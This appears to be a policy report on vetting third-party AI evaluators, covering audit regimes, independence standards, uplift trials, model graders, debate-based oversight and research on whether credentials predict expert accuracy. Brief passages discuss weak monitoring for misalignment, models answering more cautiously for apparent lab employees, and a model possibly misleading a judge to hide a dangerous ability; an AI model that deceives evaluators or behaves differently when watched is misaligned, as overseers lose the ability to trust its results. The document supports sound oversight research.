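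The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can also run its own evaluations and may appoint independent experts for them. The workshop's requirements apply to evaluators that developers hire and were not meant to cover the experts the Commission appoints.

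Even an excellent evaluator could accurately answer the wrong question by accepting a developer's definition of success. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers still partly set their own criteria for safety. They take positions on what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but are not required to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

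### The White House accord

In the United States, leading AI companies have promised to use outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 29, 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls would help show what expertise the auditors need, but they aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

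Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a team to spend weeks trying to break its safeguards, while the other hires a firm to confirm that a safety committee met every month.

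Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. She recommends minimum qualifications for assessors and, where appropriate, accreditation, which would probably bring her company business. The gap she describes is still real, but that doesn't show that firms like hers are the best ones to fill it.

She also distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. Neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. An accountant, for example, may be qualified to check whether a company followed its release policy but not to judge whether a model could help make a pathogen.

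Some new services give customers evidence about both procedures and results. The AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, and AIUC, an AI assurance company, have announced a joint offering that pairs an examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. But these tests assess the agents rather than the testers, who could still be using a poor test.

### What evaluators ask of one another

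Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum followed this with a public letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 200 signatories. The letter calls on every leading AI company to let independent evaluators work inside it, under five conditions. One is that companies bring in several organisations, each with "deep relevant technical expertise", to cover different areas of risk. The letter does not specify how an organisation would prove that it has this expertise.

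The other four conditions deal with independence, transparency, protection from retaliation and access. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods and results, with limited redactions, and keep their funding after an unflattering report. They should have access equivalent to that of a company's highly privileged employees.

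These conditions help a competent evaluator do good work, and some would make incompetence easier to detect. For example, an outsider can find a mistake in a published method. The signatories also want companies to let evaluators reveal where their conclusions differ. If two organisations examine the same model and only one finds a serious fault, readers will at least know that one of them may be wrong.

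The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, a persistent critic of AEF-1, thinks it allows evaluators with serious conflicts of interest to look independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects to the checklist's question about whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor while working on an evaluation. Somebody who left the developer last month, recently finished a consulting job there or has a job offer from it could answer "no".

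In a recent example from the essay, one member of a team assessing Anthropic before its stock market listing was in talks with the company about a job, but the entry for simultaneous employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman's evidence comes from the disclosures METR published with the assessment. Readers could learn about the conflict only because METR disclosed more than that question required.

Another objection is that AEF-1's ban on organisational or financial control covers only the developer whose system is under evaluation, not its rivals. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, an interpretability company that OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If it still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire,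 so the case illustrates a gap in the rule but is not evidence of bias.

Bak-Coleman also thinks the standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and cannot stop evaluators from worrying that they will lose future access if they write a harsh report. The Forum's September letter, written before this critique, partly addresses the last point, since its signatories want secure funding and protection from retaliation. But a company that does not invite an evaluator back may be hard to accuse of retaliation. The signatories also acknowledge that evaluators need to do far more work on standards such as AEF-1.

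The gap on recent employment would be easy to close. Bak-Coleman notes that the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, and AEF-1 could require the same disclosure. Banning everyone with recent ties to a developer would exclude many people who understand how frontier models work, because they learned it at one of the few companies that build them. US heart associations take a middle course when they write medical guidelines, letting a panel member with a tie to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

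All these objections are about independence. A group with no connection to the AI industry could meet them all and still be unable to tell a dangerous plan from one that would not work.

### State laws and mandatory audits

California has come closer than the White House accord to defining who can be an auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. Assembly Bill 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits starting on that date.

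A "covered AI audit" is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. That definition mainly covers procedures. An auditor could confirm that a company ran the safety test it had promised, which is useful, without finding out whether the test was any good.

The laws regulate auditors, and California is still considering whether to make some outside evaluation compulsory. Newsom asked a group of experts to report in November on whether developers of the most powerful AI systems should have to accept embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit (Johnson, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

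A mandatory audit can achieve little if lawmakers define it badly. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites research suggesting that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, a problem that better auditors would not have fixed.

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay fees to fund it.

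Assigning auditors at random would prevent a bias that can arise even when every auditor is honest and competent. Suppose three organisations' methods consistently give different scores for dangerous capabilities, and the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points between organisations. The lowest of the three will typically be about 8.5 points below the average. A developer that learns which organisation tends to give low scores can hire it every time. Random assignment removes that advantage, although it does not show which of the three is right.

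### What METR could and could not check

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, published on October 20, 2026, shows what a capable outside organisation can add. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training.

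METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer with equal skill but no access to them would probably have been more reassured.

With access, METR could check the reasoning and some of the evidence, but it couldn't establish that the models were safe. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Certifying METR's competence would not have changed this, because nobody has a reliable test for whether a model is safe. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about the whole field, where it is still very difficult to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors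 want to measure.

### Too few people and too little access

Demand for evaluators could easily exceed the supply. If the six companies in the White House accord each let two organisations examine four areas of risk, and each organisation assigned three people to each area, the evaluations would require 144 specialists. The outside review of Mythos 5.1 found that much of Anthropic's evidence may have come from fewer than ten experts.

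An audit team also needs a wide range of skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks it should have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because auditors cannot check the work of a role they do not understand. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that he also wants auditors to have access "to people, primarily". He thinks a million documents are no more useful to them than none if nobody explains which ones matter.

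Embedded evaluators would get that access, but they would be less independent. Chiodo worries that auditors who work inside a company will befriend the staff and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating individual evaluators would reduce the risk, and the AI Office plans to discuss this in January. But each newcomer would have to learn how the company works, which is a serious drawback when skilled people are scarce.

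Working inside an AI lab may even affect an evaluator's results. Transluce reported in August 2026 that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to be AI lab employees. An embedded evaluator using an employee's account might see slightly safer behaviour than the public would. Evaluators could check for this by running the same tests from an ordinary account.

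Rules meant to guarantee quality can also protect established evaluators from competition. An evaluator needs a track record to qualify, but often needs a developer's permission to build one. The AI Office chose participants for its July workshop partly for their experience in evaluating advanced models. That was a sensible way to get good advice, but established evaluators may have helped shape rules that will apply to their future competitors.

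Accreditation also has fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on small organisations. If it cost $200,000 a year, it would add $10,000 to each evaluation for a company that did 20 a year and $100,000 for one that did two. Separate rules in each jurisdiction would multiply the expense. OpenAI supported California's laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, partly because it feared a state-specific regime would add to regulatory fragmentation. Cost is also a problem for small developers that buy evaluations, and Desai warns that an expensive assurance process could shut them out.

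An open proficiency test would help new evaluators enter the market. A university group that had never worked for a developer could show that its graders find planted errors as reliably as an established firm's. Regulators could then let the group start with low-risk evaluations and extend its accreditation as its record grew. The clearinghouse's fees could pay for the test, so small groups would not have to.

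## The case for relying less on expert judgment

The approaches described so far all try to find better judges, but some evaluators would rather need fewer judges. To find out whether an AI model could help a beginner make a virus, they would give beginners the model and watch what they manage to do, rather than ask a virologist. Where an experiment is impractical, they would give the model tasks that a computer can check, or have another AI model do the grading.

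The three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 disagreed, and nobody could settle their disagreement. Having people attempt a task avoids this problem, because anyone can count how many succeed.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind, an uplift trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked for eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI beforehand, and nobody received scientific instruction.

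The tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. To succeed on the main measure, a participant had to grow human cells, assemble two pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Instruments determined most of the results. An automatic counter measured how many cells were alive, sequencing showed whether the DNA matched the target, and a standard laboratory test measured the amount of virus. Two coordinators shuffled the samples from both groups so that the staff assessing them did not know who had used AI. The researchers counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures.

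Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which makes it weak evidence that the models made no difference.

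Other measures slightly favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

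### How quickly the result aged

The trial cannot show how much today's models would help. Most participants' AI assistance came from models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which developers have since replaced several times. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the participants' conversations with the models and finds several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. It also finds that the older models handled poorly written prompts much less well. A new trial might well find a larger effect, but the number of beginners who succeed may not rise as much as the quality of the models' advice on paper.

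Many findings about AI models quickly go out of date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models. By September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened.

The internet group's results should stay useful longer because they do not depend on any model. Before the trial, experts disagreed about how often a beginner would succeed with the internet alone. A later trial could start from the measured success rate, though it would still need its own control group.

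### Where the trial still needed experts

The instruments could measure a sample, but people had to decide what to measure and how much was enough. Hong and colleagues consulted an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security on the design. After the work ended, but before anyone knew which participants had used AI, the researchers cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original threshold because they had given participants too little material to reach it. The timing protected the comparison from favouritism, but only a biologist can judge whether the new threshold was sensible.

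The researchers also chose the size of the trial based on the success rates they expected, which were 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks proved much harder than expert consultation and pilot testing had suggested, which is the main reason the result is so uncertain.

Explaining a result takes judgment too. One step required participants to choose the right DNA fragments from a collection. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct fragments, but only 12 of them assembled the DNA, which suggests that most failed because they lacked practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks, however, and found that many participants had requested several fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate among people with a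 workable approach was therefore 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56), which makes bad advice from the models a much more important part of the explanation.

### Tasks that a computer can check

Computer-checked tasks are far cheaper than laboratory trials. An evaluator can run a model's program on test cases and check whether the outputs are correct, without asking a programmer's opinion. Somebody still has to write good test cases, because faulty programs can pass weak ones.

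Questions can also come from real work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal et al., 2026) takes its 149 tasks from changes that scientists made to published laboratory protocols during their own experiments, so question writers do not have to invent realistic problems. A scientist's change may not be a good one, however, so domain experts reviewed the tasks and the researchers kept only those with high ratings. A grader also has to mark the open-ended answers against a rubric.

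### Checking a model grader against people

Many evaluators now have a model apply the rubric to open-ended answers, as OpenAI did for HealthBench. To validate the model, they have it grade a sample of answers that human experts have also graded, then check whether it agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with one another. *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, made this comparison with two experts on 101 tasks. Cohen's kappa between the experts was 0.589. OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 0.603 with the two experts, so by this measure it could replace either of them.

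A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts and a model each compared the same ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The model agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. This may mean the model was the better judge, though with just ten pairs the 68% is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%).

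If each expert is right 70% of the time, the model is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two experts will agree on 58% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while the model and an expert will agree on 68% (0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3).

But suppose instead that the experts and the model all prefer longer reports, and that the longer report is better only half the time. If the experts choose the longer one 70% of the time and the model chooses it 95% of the time, two experts again agree 58% of the time, and an expert and the model agree 68% of the time. But now they are all right only half the time. No amount of agreement data can distinguish the two cases, but testing the experts and the model on reports with planted errors could.

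A grader also has to be validated on answers that resemble the ones it will mark. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning about German law, a model grader's average mark was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average. But on whether an answer reached the correct result, the correlation between human and model marks was 0.76 for answers written by people and 0.62 for answers written by models. The study had too few reviewers to show that the grader was reliably worse on model-written answers. Still, AI evaluations consist of model-written answers, and a grader validated on students' essays might not be good enough for them.

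Models also tend to favour their own writing, one of only three effects that Queen and Zou found had grown stronger. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research that links this preference partly to how familiar the text is to the grader, so using a grader from another developer may not fully solve the problem.

### Judging work above one's own level

Grading becomes harder for both human and model graders as models overtake the experts who grade them. Suppose a reviewer gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right and marks a model's answer correct whenever it matches their own. The model gets 90% right, and its mistakes are independent of the reviewer's. They will disagree on 34% of the questions, and the model will be right in about four out of five of those disagreements. The reviewer will score the model at 66%. If the model improves to 99%, its score will rise only to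 about 70%.

Outcome tests rely less on expert judgment, since counting live cells does not require understanding how a participant kept them alive. Checking an answer can also be easier than producing it. A reviewer who could not have found a fault in a long program may be able to confirm it once somebody points to the line. Researchers have tried to use this by having strong models argue in front of a weaker judge.

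*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with human judges who had no expertise in the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, and the judges chose between the statements. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. A single adviser who argued for one answer did not help.

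These judges started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate corrected some of those beliefs, but the judges' accuracy afterward, 57.6%, was still not much better than guessing. A weighted vote among several judges did better, at 65.3%. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

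Debate seems to help a weak judge when the critic is clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks the criticisms for itself. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and another criticise it. The critic helped in the three of five pairings of strong and weak models that met these conditions, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage and the judge tended to treat its objections as testimony rather than check them. A single criticism worked about as well as a longer exchange.

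An evaluator could therefore test the critic and the judge on problems with known answers before relying on them. Elasky and colleagues could do this because a computer can check code and logic puzzles. They do not know whether their findings apply to subjects where a computer cannot check the answers, which are the subjects where evaluators most need help.

Weak judges may do better when the models advising them cooperate than when they debate. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, took difficult questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. The models looked for the exact point on which they differed, and either could change its position. Weak model judges then chose the right answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate and 57.0% when the two models gave separate advice.

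The judges contributed very little to this result. One judge accepted the advisers' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, and so almost never caught a wrong answer they agreed on. The stronger adviser's original answers were right 64.6% of the time, but to rely on them an evaluator would have to know which adviser was stronger. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers are honest. A safety evaluator can't assume this, because a model may mislead the judge to hide a dangerous ability.

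### What an experiment leaves undecided

Defenders of expert judgment can reply that outcome trials are too slow to guide most releases. In an essay published by METR (2026), one of the biology trial's senior authors reports that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. The essay proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests developers use for each release can be trusted. It describes money as a smaller obstacle than finding talented people, especially to run the operations, so a policy of relying on fewer experts could run into a shortage of other skilled staff.

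The trial also covered only one threat, a beginner trying to do laboratory work. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns well-resourced teams and novel weapons. A trial of that threat would need expert participants, who are harder to recruit, and the organisers would have to define success for something nobody has made. They could test only a harmless substitute, and specialists would have to judge whether it was similar enough to the weapon.

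Even in studies of novices, the choice of task can reverse the conclusion. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI models outperformed a group with only internet access, and even experts, on biology tasks done at a computer. Both studies observed what people achieved, but someone who understands how an attack would unfold has to decide how much weight each study deserves.

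The last step is to turn a trial result into an estimate of risk. Forecasters surveyed for Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement with AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Even if the trial measured that improvement, the estimated doubling of risk would still be the forecasters' opinion.

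## Whether credentials, experience and reputation predict accuracy

Anyone who hires experts by their credentials assumes that better-qualified people give more accurate answers. Researchers have tested that assumption on scientists, doctors, office workers, political commentators and fingerprint examiners, but hardly ever on people who evaluate AI.

### Six workshops with scientists

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) studied 123 life-science experts, from relative novices to people with decades of experience, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. After brief introductions, participants privately rated themselves and everyone else from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on a set of factual questions. Each group then answered 5 to 10 questions from its own field in the IDEA protocol's four-step format. Participants discussed their answers and then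 answered again.

The experts largely agreed on who would do well. Self-ratings correlated with colleagues' ratings at 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most people were strangers who had heard each other speak for about a minute. In all six groups, people with more years of experience got higher ratings.

The researchers then compared each person's average rating from colleagues with the error in that person's answers. A negative correlation means the more respected experts tended to make smaller errors.

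| Workshop | People | Questions | Correlation before discussion | Correlation after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and plant biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
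| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of these correlations was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that status is a poor guide to accuracy and that the only way to find the accurate people in a group is to test them.

However, their data are consistent with a modest benefit. Five of the six correlations after discussion favoured the more respected experts, though one of the five was practically zero. The groups were very small. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.444 to be significant, and the risk analysts' was 0.441. If the true correlation were 0.2, a workshop of that size would have only about a 13% chance of detecting it.

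Roughly pooling the six groups, with more weight on the larger ones, gives a correlation of −0.19 before discussion and −0.18 after it. The 95% confidence intervals run from just under −0.35 to just above zero. If −0.18 is about right, the more respected of two randomly chosen participants would be the more accurate one about 56% of the time, which is slightly better than chance.

The tests were also short, and luck on a short test weakens any correlation with its scores. If only half of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between people, a true correlation of 0.3 would be measured as about 0.21.

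The workshops provide less evidence about degrees than about reputation, because the published comparison with accuracy uses only colleagues' ratings. In four of the six groups, those ratings correlated only weakly, if at all, with people's qualifications (correlations of 0.02 to 0.20), in some cases because nearly everyone had a postgraduate degree.

Burgman and colleagues' clearest result is that average accuracy improved after discussion in every workshop, and that the average of the group's final answers was usually at least as good as the initial answers of its most respected member. The exception was the risk-analysis workshop, where the most respected member was the second most accurate and slightly beat the average. An evaluator who can consult several experts would therefore usually do better to average their answers than to defer to the most respected one.

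### What employers have learned about degrees and experience

There is much more data on hiring than on scientists' guesses. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on how well hiring methods predict job performance. Years of education had a correlation of 0.10 with performance, and years of job experience 0.18. The correlation was 0.48 for tests of job knowledge and 0.54 for work samples, in which candidates do a piece of the actual job, such as repairing a series of faulty motors.

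Some of those figures were too high. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers had routinely applied too large a statistical correction. Its revised estimates are 0.40 for job knowledge tests, 0.33 for work samples and 0.07 for years of experience. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, have the highest estimate, at 0.42.

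Counting only relevant experience barely improves predictions of job performance. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) combined 44 samples with 11,785 workers and found a correlation of 0.06 between experience before hiring and later performance. For experience in a relevant task, job or occupation, the correlation was 0.07. Experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started a job, which is encouraging for short evaluation projects, but only a few studies tested this.

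How employers measure experience may matter more than how much they require. An older meta-analysis, which was not limited to experience before hiring, found an overall correlation of 0.27 between experience and job performance. The correlation was above 0.4 when studies measured how many times someone had done a task rather than how long they had worked. Asking candidates how many experimental protocols they have reviewed could therefore be more useful than asking when they got their doctorate.

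Education correlates more strongly with objective measures of performance (0.24) than with supervisors' ratings (0.09), according to *Does education level matter?* (2009), a blog post about a meta-analysis in which the management researchers Ng and Feldman combined nearly 300 studies. Ng and Feldman conclude that education is a reasonably valid way to screen applicants, but the blogger thinks employers should not rely on it because other methods are much better. The higher correlation is probably more relevant to AI evaluation, since accuracy is an objective measure and supervisors also reward people for being pleasant to work with.

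The next table converts the main correlations into the chance that, of two randomly chosen people, the one who ranks higher on the predictor also performs better. A useless predictor would give 50%. The conversion assumes that the predictor and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Predictor | Source | Correlation | Chance that the higher-ranked person performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant experience before hiring | Van Iddekinge and colleagues | 0.07 | 52% |
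| Years of education | Schmidt and Hunter | 0.10 | 53% |
| Education, objective measures of performance | *Does education level matter?* | 0.24 | 58% |
| Work sample | Sackett and colleagues | 0.33 | 61% |
| Job knowledge test | Sackett and colleagues | 0.40 | 63% |
| Structured interview | Sackett and colleagues | 0.42 | 64% |

Even the best methods pick the wrong person more than a third of the time, but the differences between methods add up over many hires. An evaluator who hired the top quarter of applicants on a job knowledge test could expect those hires to perform, on average, about half a standard deviation better than the whole applicant pool. Hiring the quarter with the most years of experience would yield a gain of less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

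The correlations also vary a lot between settings. Sackett and colleagues estimate that job knowledge tests have a correlation of at least 0.23 with performance in about nine settings out of ten. For years of experience, the correlation is at least −0.07 in the same share of settings, so in some workplaces more experienced people perform slightly worse.

These findings support giving applicants trial tasks, as *XpertBench* and METR did. The findings are only indirect evidence about graders, because overall job performance includes things such as punctuality and teamwork that have nothing to do with spotting a flawed answer.

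### Clinicians and political forecasters

Studies of clinical judgment come closer to what graders do, because a clinician looks at a case and decides what is wrong. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) found that clinicians with more education and experience were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. At that size, a more experienced clinician would be more accurate than a less experienced one about 53% of the time. A later analysis of studies from 1997 to 2010, covering 6,685 clinicians, found an effect of 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26). Experience therefore seems to help, but so little that it would rarely justify choosing one clinician over another.

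In medicine, long experience can predict worse performance. NEJM Clinician summarises a review of 59 articles that compared doctors' age, or years since medical school, with their knowledge, adherence to recommended standards and patients' health. Older doctors tended to do worse. One likely reason is that a doctor who qualified 30 years ago learned standards that have since changed. A virologist who has spent ten years in management may likewise be out of date on laboratory methods.

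*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, is the best-known study of expert forecasts. Over about two decades, Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Neither a doctorate nor years of experience made much difference to their accuracy. Specialists were hardly better in their own field than experts from other fields who followed the news. The experts journalists consulted most often were, if anything, less accurate than the rest.

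Tetlock's experts made clearly better forecasts than undergraduates who had read only short briefings. Knowing something about a country's politics helped, but beyond a fairly low level, more expertise hardly improved the forecasts.

### Eighty studies of expert accuracy

*The Quality of Expert Judgment* (Forrester, 2005), a University of Maryland dissertation, gives a more favourable picture of some credentials. Forrester collected 80 published case studies that compared experts' judgments with the truth, in fields from medicine to forecasting. Forrester then recorded what each study reported about its experts and checked which attributes were associated with higher accuracy.

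The statistic eta measures the strength of each link, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship).

| Attribute | Average accuracy with it | Average accuracy without it | Eta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification or specialised training | 80.0% | 63.1% | 0.441 |
| Publications in the field | 77.8% | 67.4% | 0.260 |
| Nomination by peers | 76.8% | 73.1% | 0.089 |
| Membership of a professional organisation | 75.2% | 70.6% | 0.031 |

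The ranking is plausible because specialised training teaches people to do a particular task, while almost anyone in a profession can join its association. The weak result for peer nomination is also consistent with what Burgman and colleagues found about reputation.

But Forrester compared whole studies, not individual experts who had answered the same questions. If certified specialists mostly appeared in studies of fairly easy diagnoses, and uncertified experts in studies of hard forecasts, certification would look valuable even if it made no difference to accuracy.

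Experts with less than five years of experience averaged 61% accuracy, those with five to ten years 68%, and those with more than ten years 65%. The 67.5% of studies that did not state the experts' experience averaged 81%. Omitting this information cannot make experts more accurate, so these studies must have differed from the others in some other way, such as having easier tasks.

The result also depends on how Forrester treats the missing figures. The eta for experience is 0.293 when studies with missing figures form a separate category, but it rises to 0.506 if all the experts in those studies had more than ten years of experience, as descriptions such as "well-trained" might suggest. The 17-point advantage for certified experts is therefore a reason to test whether certification helps, not an estimate of how much it helps.

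### Why a useful credential can seem useless

A credential can separate experts from novices very well and still be useless for choosing among experts. This is because of range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when everyone in a study is similar on the thing being measured. For example, a study that includes only people with doctorates cannot show whether a doctorate helps.

The size of the effect follows from a standard formula:

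*r* = *uR* / √(1 − *R*² + *u*²*R*²)

*R* is the correlation in the whole population, *r* is the correlation in the selected group, and *u* is the group's spread on the predictor divided by the population's. If biology training had a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy among all adults, and the members of an evaluation team varied only a fifth as much in their training as all adults do, the correlation within the team would be about 0.11. A researcher who studied only the team could conclude that training hardly matters.

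Forrester cites two medical studies that show the difference between the two kinds of comparison. In one, expert cardiologists correctly estimated the presence of serious coronary artery disease 76% of the time, compared with 73% for randomly chosen cardiologists and internists. In the other, expert nurses scored 72% on using the right cues in critical heart care, compared with 23% for novices. The tasks were different, so the gaps of 3 and 49 points are not strictly comparable, but they are what one would expect from range restriction.

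Schmidt and Hunter note the same pattern for years of education, which have a correlation of about 0.55 with mental ability in the general population. They assume the correlation is close to zero among applicants for the same job, because people with very different amounts of schooling seldom apply for the same work.

Researchers disagree about how much to correct for range restriction in hiring studies. Sackett and colleagues point out that about 80% of these studies test current employees, and that employers seldom used the test under study to hire them. The employees' scores therefore vary almost as much as applicants' scores, and a large correction exaggerates the test's value. Critics replied that this approach leaves out corrections that some studies need. In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett and colleagues answer that they support a correction whenever the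 information needed for it is available, and that omitting the correction usually causes only a modest underestimate.

That dispute is about the difference between employees and applicants. Whether to require a doctorate at all depends on the much larger difference between applicants and the general public, which the dispute does not affect. The low correlations are good evidence against ranking qualified candidates by education or experience, but poor evidence for opening a virology evaluation to people who have never studied biology.

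Flexible entry rules can also hide the value of a credential. *ABC-Bench* accepted either a PhD or equivalent industry experience. Under such a rule, people without a doctorate qualify through their industry experience, so they might do as well as the PhDs even if doctoral training improves performance.

### Credentialed examiners who take tests

Fingerprint examiners' work resembles grading. They compare a crime-scene print with a known person's print and decide whether the two match. Courts have long accepted them as experts, and some examiners have claimed to be practically infallible.

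*The Proficiency of Experts* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2018) analysed the results of proficiency tests that fingerprint examiners took between 1995 and 2016. It found surprisingly high rates of false positives, in which an examiner declares a match between prints from different people. The University of Virginia School of Law reports that error rates also varied widely, so a court could not safely assume that any one examiner was typical.

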